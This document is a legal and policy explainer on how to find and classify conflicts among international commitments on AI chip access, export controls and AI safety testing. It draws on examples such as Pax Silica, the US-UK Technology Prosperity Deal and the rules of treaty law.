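# Conflicting Bilateral Commitments in AI Governance and Compute Access: How to Find, Judge and Repair Them

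## The agreements on AI chips, export controls and safety, and how they can collide

Governments and AI developers have made many separate promises to one another about AI. Some concern AI chips and who may have them, and others concern the testing of dangerous models. They made most of these promises in pairs or small groups, and no court or organisation is responsible for keeping them consistent. A party that has made promises to two partners may therefore be unable to keep both.

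In a hypothetical case, State A promises State B to apply the same export controls on AI chips that B applies. A few months later, A promises State C, a large customer, that servers containing AI chips may pass through A's ports to C without a licence. A can keep both promises at first because B does not restrict sales to C. Then B adds C to its list of restricted destinations. Although nobody has amended either agreement or acted in bad faith, A must now require a licence for every shipment to C to keep its promise to B, and let the same shipments through without one to keep its promise to C.

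A *commitment* is any promise by a state or developer about future conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. An *export control* is a national rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. A's promise to B is an *alignment clause*, in which one state promises to match another's export controls, sanctions or trade restrictions. It is also a *dynamic reference*, because it refers to B's rules as they stand at any given time. What A had promised therefore changed on the day B changed its list.

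### Chips, licences and safety promises

AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers train a large model by running data through it on thousands of these chips, often for months, and need more of them afterwards to serve users. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals for AI treaties and explained why so many of them start from computing power. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Chips are also physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase the review takes from earlier work by Girish Sastry and others. Customs officers can count server racks at a border, which they cannot do with algorithms.

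States bargain over *compute access*, the ability to buy, host or rent the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. A company that cannot import chips may still rent time on them in another country's data centre. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals by Chinese companies, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

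An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination and user, often with conditions on what the buyer may do next. Officials can refuse or delay it. US rules also follow many chips after they leave the country, so a buyer who *re-exports* them, or sends them from one foreign state to another, may need American permission too. State A's promise to C could therefore conflict with American law even if A had promised Washington nothing. Which chips officials will license is a political choice that can change. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. The buyer's government may also set limits. Beijing let only a small number of Chinese companies buy the H200 and capped the quantities, according to The Korea Times'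 *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

AI safety commitments typically concern testing, the sharing of information about incidents, or human control over certain decisions. In testing, evaluators probe a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and in many treaty proposals whether the developer may continue depends on the result. The duty to test usually applies above a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with initial thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold range. They also stress that the tests are immature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has cautioned that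 evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A government that promises to test is therefore committing to a procedure, and its partner would be unwise to read the promise as a guarantee about the model.

Incident sharing means telling a partner when an AI system has caused serious harm or looks likely to. Promising human control means agreeing that people will make certain decisions, most often military ones.

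### Who has signed what by December 2026

Newspapers call nearly all of the following commitments "agreements", but they differ in legal force. A *treaty* is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, whatever its title. A *non-binding instrument* is a declaration, memorandum or joint statement that its signatories do not intend to be legally enforceable. This section covers both kinds, as well as promises that nobody seems to have written down.

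From 2025 the United States negotiated bilateral "reciprocal trade" agreements that offered partners better tariff terms in return for market access and cooperation on economic security. The security terms may include an alignment clause. Malaysia, which signed such an agreement in October 2025, is one of the states that also have commitments to Beijing.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have negotiated with the US government for large quantities of American AI chips, offering investment and security assurances. Each shipment still depends on US export law.

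**Pax Silica** is the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI.

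On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, along with three Middle Eastern states: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted, sets out a common understanding of two things that need protection. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, networks and energy systems on which AI supply chains depend. The State Department's summary lists five proposed working groups, one of them on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs".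 (The text speaks of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.)

The verbs matter when looking for a conflict. The ten governments *affirm*, *recognise* and *declare a common understanding*, but the only concrete step they resolve to take is to set up working groups. Business Today described the signatories as committed to strengthening safeguards against theft and illicit transfer, but they did not write that commitment. They did reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each keeps its own policy. Others may have signed since. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

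Asked about the accord, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, as reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department had said the initiative aimed to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, and was not meant to isolate any country.

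The **World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** is China's counter-offer. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation. None of the aims Xinhua lists concerns chips or export controls, so joining WAICO need not conflict with a promise to align with Washington. Kazakhstan, which like Malaysia has commitments to both Washington and Beijing, will still have to check whether its own commitments conflict.

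**AI safety institutes** are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. They cooperate mostly through memoranda, such as the one the UK and the US signed in April 2024 to develop tests together. These memoranda are usually non-binding, but the work may still require an institute to give a foreign partner information that a developer shared in confidence.

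The **Council of Europe convention** on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, but it is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three of the Council's member states. Three months must then pass before it takes effect at the start of the next month. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Because of the three-month wait, ratifications in November could not have brought the convention into force by December. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel have signed both this convention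 and the San Francisco Declaration.

**The US-China dialogue.** The United States and China have agreed on little about AI. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. According to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times, the Chinese side tied progress on safety to the removal of US chip controls. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

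China and the United States resumed talks in September 2026 under their trade consultation mechanism, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls had not come up in the AI talks this time, The Korea Times reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips.

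According to VOA, the channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Its purpose was also unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The two sides had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

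The statement on military AI is even more poorly documented. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed Bessent's version beside the Chinese one, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. Bessent's account and the vaguer Chinese one are fair evidence that the leaders discussed human control, but they give little support for any particular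 duty.

**Developers' contracts and pledges.** Companies promise customers compute and model access, and publish safety policies for their models. Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing for some dangerous capabilities. A government order can conflict with either kind of commitment.

Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, none of which ranks above the others, a *regime complex*. Little scholarship appears to deal directly with conflicts among AI agreements. Much of the writing on international AI agreements argues for new ones. Scholefield and colleagues, for instance, end by proposing a treaty under which safety institutes could pause the development of dangerous models. Anyone who needs to know whether two existing promises conflict has to apply the general law of treaties, most of it far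 older than these agreements, to their texts.

### Contradiction, tension and difference of policy

Commentators use the word "conflict" for three situations that call for different responses.

In an *open contradiction*, a state cannot keep both promises whatever it does. State A is in this position after B restricts C, because A breaks one promise if it demands the licence and the other if it does not. This can happen only when both promises impose specific duties, so the trade and chip deals are the most likely places to find it. The San Francisco Declaration and WAICO's published aims are too general to contradict each other in this way, however much their sponsors disagree.

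A *tension* exists where two promises favour different actions but a state can keep both if it acts carefully. Suppose A had promised C only to make re-export as easy as its own law allows. A could then demand the licence and process the application in two days. Differing safety thresholds are usually tensions too. If one agreement requires oversight above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and another requires it above 10<sup>25</sup>, a state can honour both by applying the lower figure.

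The US position towards its Pax Silica partners is a real and less comfortable example. In the San Francisco Declaration, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" as well as the need to protect them. Five months earlier, in the same month as a Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to disable access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, as The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported. A State Department representative replied that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That is logically correct, and a promise that only recognises the importance of access leaves room for a cut-off. But a partner that had built a public service on those models might still doubt that it could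 rely on the promise.

US commitments to its partners are also in tension with its planned cooperation with China. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days later, the US and its partners declared that safeguarding sensitive technologies, including "knowledge", was a shared endeavour. A detailed method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon could count as such knowledge. The US can probably keep both commitments by sharing general test procedures and withholding results and technical details. Trump seemed to favour such limits when he said of American AI after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

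A *mere difference of policy* involves no incompatible promises. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align more closely with US restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it, as IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported in December. Dutch opposition is compatible with the country's membership of Pax Silica. Cooperation in enforcing "respective policies", which the San Francisco Declaration traces back to Pax Silica's founding declaration, does not commit members to adopting US policy. If the Dutch government had signed a clause requiring alignment, the same disagreement could have put it in breach.

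The parties may disagree about which situation they are in. In October 2025, Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan that paused a round of escalating tariffs and export controls, and they have since extended it to January 2027. The analyst Paul Triolo told The Korea Times in September that Chinese officials regard any new US controls as a violation of that truce, and he expected Beijing to respond with wider controls on rare earths. Greer said that the US had excluded export controls that are "national security issues" from its trade talks. The Commerce Department's November step against rented computing power therefore openly contradicts the truce on the Chinese reading, while on the American reading the truce never covered it. Choosing between the two readings requires knowing the exact words the leaders agreed on and judging whether they are binding.

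## Collecting the commitments and establishing their legal force

The exact wording of even a public document can be hard to establish. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, a news report on the December 2025 launch, reproduced what it called the complete Pax Silica Declaration. The Lithuanian government's website carries another *Pax Silica Declaration*, which shares most of its sentences with the NE Global version. In the NE Global version, the signatories seek to build "only trusted information networks", including data centres, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The Lithuanian version omits the word "only" and the phrase about countries or entities of concern. It also uses "cooperation" where the NE Global version refers to "coordinating" the enforcement of policies.

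A state whose data centres run on Chinese equipment might hesitate to sign the first version but could comfortably sign the second. Anyone comparing Pax Silica with that state's promises to China has to find out which version the state signed.

Reports also differ on who signed, and only the signature page could settle the matter. NE Global counted the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that signed on 12 December. ITIF lists seven founders, and neither country is among them. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* puts the number at eleven.

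### Building the inventory

The researcher starts by listing everyone the state or developer has dealt with on chips, export controls or AI safety. For each one, the researcher searches the most formal sources first.

Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, member states must register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them in the United Nations Treaty Series. No party may invoke an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or any other UN organ. But states often register treaties late and rarely submit non-binding instruments, so an empty search result is weak evidence that no commitment exists. For a treaty among many states, the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the original) publishes a list of signatures and ratifications.

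Among national collections, the US State Department posts binding agreements in its Treaties and Other International Acts Series. It posts non-binding ones on a separate page, as downloadable archives sorted by month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Two more pages give the legal authority for each kind. GAO, Congress's audit office, found no way to search across the four pages by country, agency or subject (*International Commitments*, 2026). Someone who wants to find everything the United States has promised Japan must therefore open the archives one by one.

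The partner's website may be more helpful. Lithuania, for example, published both the text of the Pax Silica Declaration and a note explaining its legal status. Trade and foreign ministries often post annexes and *side letters*, letters that negotiators exchange alongside an agreement to add to or explain its terms. A promise in a side letter can be as binding as one in the main text.

Official fact sheets are useful mainly as clues that a text exists. In a February 2026 fact sheet, the State Department announced eleven new bilateral frameworks or memoranda on critical minerals and mentioned ten earlier ones. The government has withheld the texts, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that sued to obtain them.

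Contracts between companies seldom appear on government websites, but stock-exchange rules commonly require listed companies to disclose contracts that matter to investors. A large chip order or data-centre lease may therefore appear in a filing, often with prices and quantities blacked out.

For each document, the inventory should hold:

- the title, the date of signature and the exact bodies that signed;
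- the date on which it took effect, if it has;
- a saved copy of the text, with its source and language;
- every annex, side letter and other agreement that it mentions;
- each separate promise, written out as who must do what, for whom and by when;
- every dynamic reference, with a copy of the other party's rules as they stood on the day of the search;
- the terms for leaving, and any *conflict clause*, which is a clause on how the agreement relates to the parties' other agreements;
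- its legal force, with the words that support that judgement.

The signing bodies matter because two documents can share a name. On 18 September 2025, the US and British governments signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. The same day, NTIA (2025), an agency of the US Commerce Department, announced a memorandum with a British department on implementing the deal. A researcher who records the two memoranda as one could miss a promise or attribute it to the wrong body.

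No search can prove that nothing is missing. The search can reasonably stop once every agreement mentioned in a collected text is itself in the inventory, the two partners' lists match, and each ministry has confirmed in writing that it has nothing to add. Ministries may resist the last step. GAO found that the State Department asks agencies each month to reply only if they have a non-binding instrument to report, so it cannot tell an agency with nothing to report from one that forgot. When GAO recommended asking for confirmation, the department replied that this would be unreasonable and perhaps unlawful (Hollis 2026, *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*). The inventory also needs a closing date, because a partner can change what a dynamic reference covers at any time by changing its export controls.

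### Why conflicting terms go unnoticed

A government may make two conflicting promises without anyone in it having seen them side by side. A US agency that wants to conclude a binding agreement must first send the draft to the State Department, whose lawyers check its legal basis. GAO explains that the agency needs no such permission for a non-binding instrument. The agency judges for itself whether the instrument is important enough to report, and submits the text only after concluding it. The Energy Department could therefore offer a partner time on its supercomputers in the same month that the Commerce Department prepared new limits on that partner, without any one office having seen both texts beforehand.

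Three American law professors, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), sued for government records under the Freedom of Information Act to investigate how much of this activity goes undisclosed. Their paper, *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, covers *executive agreements*, which bind the United States internationally although the President has not submitted them for the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* reports that such lawsuits revealed large numbers of unpublished agreements, as well as agreements that reached Congress late or without the required background statements.

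A second study by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), concluded that the executive branch had made many of the most consequential recent US agreements wholly or largely in non-binding form. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to the researchers' lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. At that time, the law did not require the government to report any of these to Congress.

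Congress changed this with amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act that took effect in September 2023. The original act of 1972 made the State Department send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect. The department must now report every month, covering each agreement once after it is final and again after it takes effect. It must state the legal authority for each agreement and publish most texts within 120 days after they take effect. For the first time, the same duties cover "qualifying" non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if one can reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 a senator used such a letter to obtain the texts of US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people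 removed from the United States.

The act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so the 6,000 or so that the professors found could largely stay out of the new reports. This is a serious gap for anyone tracking promises on military AI, although the State Department did report a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Oral commitments may be another gap. The act requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones. These probably include what Trump and Xi told each other in Shenzhen about human control of military AI.

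Compliance has been patchy. Between October 2023 and March 2025 the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress, 88 of them non-binding by Hollis's count. It reported 90 of the 311 late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. It did not report one agreement of 4 November 2024 until the end of March 2025. GAO checked the department's website in July 2025 for a random sample of 156, and estimated that the department had published 86% of what it was required to, and 53% on time.

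GAO estimated that the department had published all of its non-binding instruments, 78% of them by the deadline, while it had published 77% of binding agreements overall and 38% by the deadline. The sample came from what agencies had reported, and GAO found no reasonable assurance that they had reported everything. The figures therefore cover only how the department handles known instruments and can't be used to estimate how many others exist.

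Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, thinks matters have worsened since March 2025. The legal publication Lawfare sued the department over missing texts in March 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*). The court let Lawfare's claims about identified agreements proceed but dismissed a broader claim about a general policy of non-compliance, according to Law.co.

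The contents of these lists can be puzzling. The State Department's list of 30 January, *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), has twelve non-binding instruments. One is only a joint fact sheet, dated 8 December, on talks with Australia. The list omits the Pax Silica Declaration, which governments signed four days later, though the department may have reported it in another month.

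A government is still bound by an agreement it fails to publish. Under a State Department regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, breaking the reporting rules does not affect an agreement's legal validity. An unpublished treaty can therefore conflict with a published one.

Summaries cause a different problem, because officials write them to announce a success. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) called the British memorandum a "landmark science and technology agreement". When the EU joined Pax Silica, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) described it as "committing to working with global partners". A reader of only these announcements might well record two binding agreements.

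### Telling a binding promise from a non-binding one

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a written agreement between states is a treaty only if it is "governed by international law". Most lawyers take this phrase to mean that the states intended to create legal rights and duties. They look for evidence of that intention in the document and in the circumstances of its signing.

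Verbs are the usual starting point. In a treaty, the *parties* "shall" do things, or they "agree" and "undertake" to do them. In a non-binding instrument, the *participants* "intend to", "should" or "seek to" do them. "Will" is ambiguous, because British drafters use it in non-binding texts and keep "shall" for treaties, but a foreign partner may read "will" as a firm promise. The next place to look is the final clauses. Provisions on ratification, entry into force, registration with the UN or compulsory settlement of disputes suggest a treaty. An express statement that the document creates no legal obligations is strong evidence that it is not a treaty.

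The leading case arose from minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed in December 1990, during talks in Doha about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. The minutes allowed the parties to take the dispute to the ICJ if Saudi mediation had not succeeded by May 1991, and Qatar did so that July. Bahrain objected that the minutes merely recorded a discussion, and its foreign minister stated that he had never meant to conclude a legally binding agreement.

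The Court rejected the objection in *Qatar v. Bahrain* in 1994. It looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn them up, and found that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments to which the ministers had consented. Having signed such a text, the Bahraini minister could not later say that he had intended only a political understanding. Qatar had registered the minutes with the UN six months late, but this did not affect their status as an agreement.

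Calling a document a "memorandum of understanding" does not reliably prevent it from being a treaty either. In 2017 the Court held that a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, partly because it contained a clause on its entry into force. A court could also find that a joint statement on AI chips was a treaty if it set out specific quantities, dates and duties and lacked a disclaimer.

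Governments would like clearer guidance on non-binding agreements. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up the topic in 2023, with the French lawyer Mathias Forteau as special rapporteur. In July 2026, Hollis reported that it was on the agendas of the Commission, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. The United States told the Commission in 2025 that it values these instruments for the flexibility to "memorialize shared understandings, make political commitments, or advance cooperation" with little procedure. The Commission's conclusions will not themselves bind states, but courts often consult its work.

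With these tests, a researcher can sort most items in the inventory into six kinds:

| Kind | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | Binding words, and proof that the parties completed the steps for entry into force | A trade agreement after both governments have ratified it |
| Executive agreement | A treaty in international law, which a US President concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote | The 2025 US-Ukraine agreement on a reconstruction investment fund |
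| Signed but not in force | Binding words, but too few ratifications or a condition still unmet | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Non-binding instrument | "Intend", "seek", a disclaimer of legal obligation | The US-UK technology memorandum |
| National regulation | One state's own rule, which it can change alone | US licensing rules for AI chips |
| Contract | Companies or public bodies as parties, and usually a choice of national law | A lease of data-centre capacity |

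Many of the newest texts are in the third row, and a signature alone can have legal effects. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has consented to be bound has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait is unduly long. The European Union has ratified the Council of Europe convention and is in the second position. Britain, Japan and the United States have only signed it and are in the first. The United States, however, has never ratified the Vienna Convention and accepts many of its rules only as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice.

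Under Article 18, a signatory need not carry out the treaty yet, and a policy that the treaty would later forbid is not automatically a breach. The clearest violations are acts that make later performance pointless. Suppose State A has signed, but not ratified, a treaty reserving a stock of chips for State B. Selling the whole stock to State C before ratifying would probably defeat the treaty's purpose, but continuing to sell C other chips would not. For a trade agreement such as Malaysia's of October 2025, the inventory therefore needs separate entries for signature and entry into force.

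### Applying the tests to Pax Silica and the US-UK memorandum

The Pax Silica Declaration is worded as a political statement. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". On compute access, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which is a promise to try, with no quantity or date. On security, they "intend to further strengthen" cooperation, with complementary actions "as appropriate". Neither version has clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes.

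Both versions of the declaration also lack a disclaimer, so the circumstances matter more. The Lithuanian government, in its note on the proposed signature, wrote that the declaration is not a treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international or national law. It took the same view of an accompanying arrangement that the United States had proposed. Before the EU signed, the Commission told member states that the declaration was "not legally binding", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. The Lithuanian and Commission statements came before signature and agree with the text, which makes them much better evidence than the statement by Bahrain's minister, who disclaimed any legal intention only after the dispute had begun. The declaration is non-binding in either version.

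The British memorandum is easier to classify because the two governments declare near its end that it is not intended to create "any legally binding obligations". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the full text of the Technology Prosperity Deal, calls them "Participants" that have "reached the following understandings". They "intend to collaborate" on AI infrastructure and on researchers' access to computing power, and they plan to advance the partnership between Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

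The disclaimer makes clear that the memorandum is not a treaty, and the wording is consistent with this. The participants chose "operative" and "discontinue" where treaty drafters would normally write "in force" and "terminate". The memorandum still resembles a treaty in some ways. Representatives signed it in duplicate, and it has provisions on amendment and on leaving, with a default period of 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date.

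Two more terms belong in the inventory. The memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate US-UK trade arrangement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. It therefore has no fixed starting date, and a trade dispute could delay cooperation on AI. The memorandum also has a conflict clause of sorts, under which nothing in it is intended to affect the participants' existing agreements, and cooperation is to take place within national law and international obligations. If a US export rule blocked British researchers' access to American computing resources, Britain could complain that the US had let it down but could not claim that the US had broken a legal commitment.

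The United States signed similar technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea in October 2025. Each should be read separately, because one changed verb or missing disclaimer could alter its legal force.

### What a non-binding promise can still do

In March 2026 France held up the EU's approval of talks on joining the Pax Silica Declaration, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*, although everyone involved understood that the result would be non-binding. By June the Commission had offered guarantees on the role of member states and had put on record that joining would not affect the EU's own rules on export controls and investment screening. French diplomats evidently expected a signature to carry political weight. Hollis observes more generally that states often face political pressure to comply with non-binding agreements, even though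 they can usually leave one at once and face no legal sanction for ignoring it.

Partners also base plans on such promises. The Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that the August 2025 EU-US joint statement guaranteed the EU access to advanced chips. But it also intended to ask Washington to confirm that the EU would have this access without export restrictions, which suggests that it did not consider the statement a strong guarantee.

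Reliance of this kind occasionally has legal consequences. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the ICJ held that France had bound itself without a treaty by publicly announcing, with the intention of being bound, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Under the principle of estoppel, a state may also lose the right to go back on a clear statement if another state has relied on that statement to its own detriment. Both principles apply only in narrow circumstances, and a partner would struggle to use either against a text like the US-UK memorandum, in which the participants expressly disclaim legal obligations.

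Interpretation is a more likely route to legal effect. When a treaty's wording is unclear, the Vienna Convention directs interpreters to consider any later agreement between the parties about its meaning. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that this later agreement need not be binding. If two signatories of the San Francisco Declaration disputed the scope of a security exception in a trade treaty between them, one could cite their common understanding of "sensitive technologies". It would have to show that both meant this understanding to apply to the treaty, which would not be easy. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) describes a similar effect for international rulings, which bind only the parties to the dispute but can, as non-binding interpretations, affect every state subject to the same rule.

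Scholars disagree about how much legal force matters. Negotiators still work to obtain binding agreements, and Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists their reasons. Breaching a binding agreement may damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties even where no court can enforce the agreement, and domestic courts sometimes can. This effort would be hard to explain if non-binding promises were just as effective. The essay *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes a further worry, that the spread of non-binding instruments will weaken the influence of traditional international law.

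Commentators on Pax Silica have the same disagreement. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Critics cited in The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* fear that signing it locks Europe into an American export-control regime. Elcano has the better reading of the text, which obliges no signatory to adopt any American rule. But the critics are worried about what officials will do next, and the text offers little reassurance about that. If a signatory later writes American restrictions into its own regulations, its companies will have to obey them, and customers' chips may be stopped at the port even though the declaration was non-binding.

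## Comparing the terms to find contradictions

Once the inventory lists every promise and its legal force, the researcher needs a definition of conflict to compare them. Lawyers disagree about when two treaty rules conflict, and the Vienna Convention does not define the word. A narrow definition may miss clashes that matter to a partner, while a broad one may include many that are harmless.

### What counts as a conflict

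In 1953 the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks gave the classic narrow definition, that a conflict in the strict sense arises only where a party to two treaties "cannot simultaneously comply with its obligations under both treaties". There is no such conflict if the party can satisfy both by obeying the stricter treaty or by not using a privilege that one of them grants. Jenks's definition covers only direct contradictions, such as State A's duty to demand a licence for the same shipments that it must let through without one. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) used much the same definition in 1998, in a dispute between Mexico and Guatemala about cement.

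Pauwelyn, in *The Role of Public International Law in the WTO* (2001), argued that Jenks's definition is too strict. His example was an environmental treaty that permits a trade restriction which WTO rules forbid. The same could happen with chips. Suppose States A and B agree not to restrict chip exports to each other, and three years later sign a safety treaty that lets either stop exports to a developer that has failed a test for dangerous capabilities. On Jenks's definition there is no conflict, because A can comply with both treaties by never stopping an export. But A then cannot use the permission it negotiated, and the older duty prevails without anyone having asked which treaty the two states meant to prevail.

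Pauwelyn would therefore also count a clash between a duty and an explicit permission as a conflict. Vranes (2006) agrees in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, borrowing a test from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen under which two rules conflict if obeying or using one would violate the other. A WTO panel also took this broad view in 1997, in a dispute over Europe's banana import rules. For Pauwelyn, however, the parties must have negotiated the permission. A state's general freedom to do whatever international law does not forbid is not enough.

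Marceau (2001), in *Conflicts of Norms and Conflicts of Jurisdictions*, defended the narrow definition of conflict. She argued that states negotiated the duty as well as the permission, and that each extra conflict a court finds gives it another chance to set aside something they agreed to. She would protect permissions through interpretation, by letting a specific permission apply instead of a general duty. She also pointed out that the bananas panel was reading a single treaty, so it could have reached the same result from the ordinary principle that every part of a treaty should have some effect.

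The broad definition is safer for compiling a list. Marceau's worry concerns courts, and a researcher who records a possible conflict does not set any commitment aside. If the list omits a conflict, A might not discover that its permission to stop exports is useless until it needs it. The international-law site Völkerrechtsblog attributes an "empirical gap" in the study of such conflicts in international relations partly to lawyers' very narrow definition. The narrow definition is still useful for sorting the list afterwards, because an open contradiction guarantees a breach, whereas a state whose duty blocks a permission can avoid one by not using the permission.

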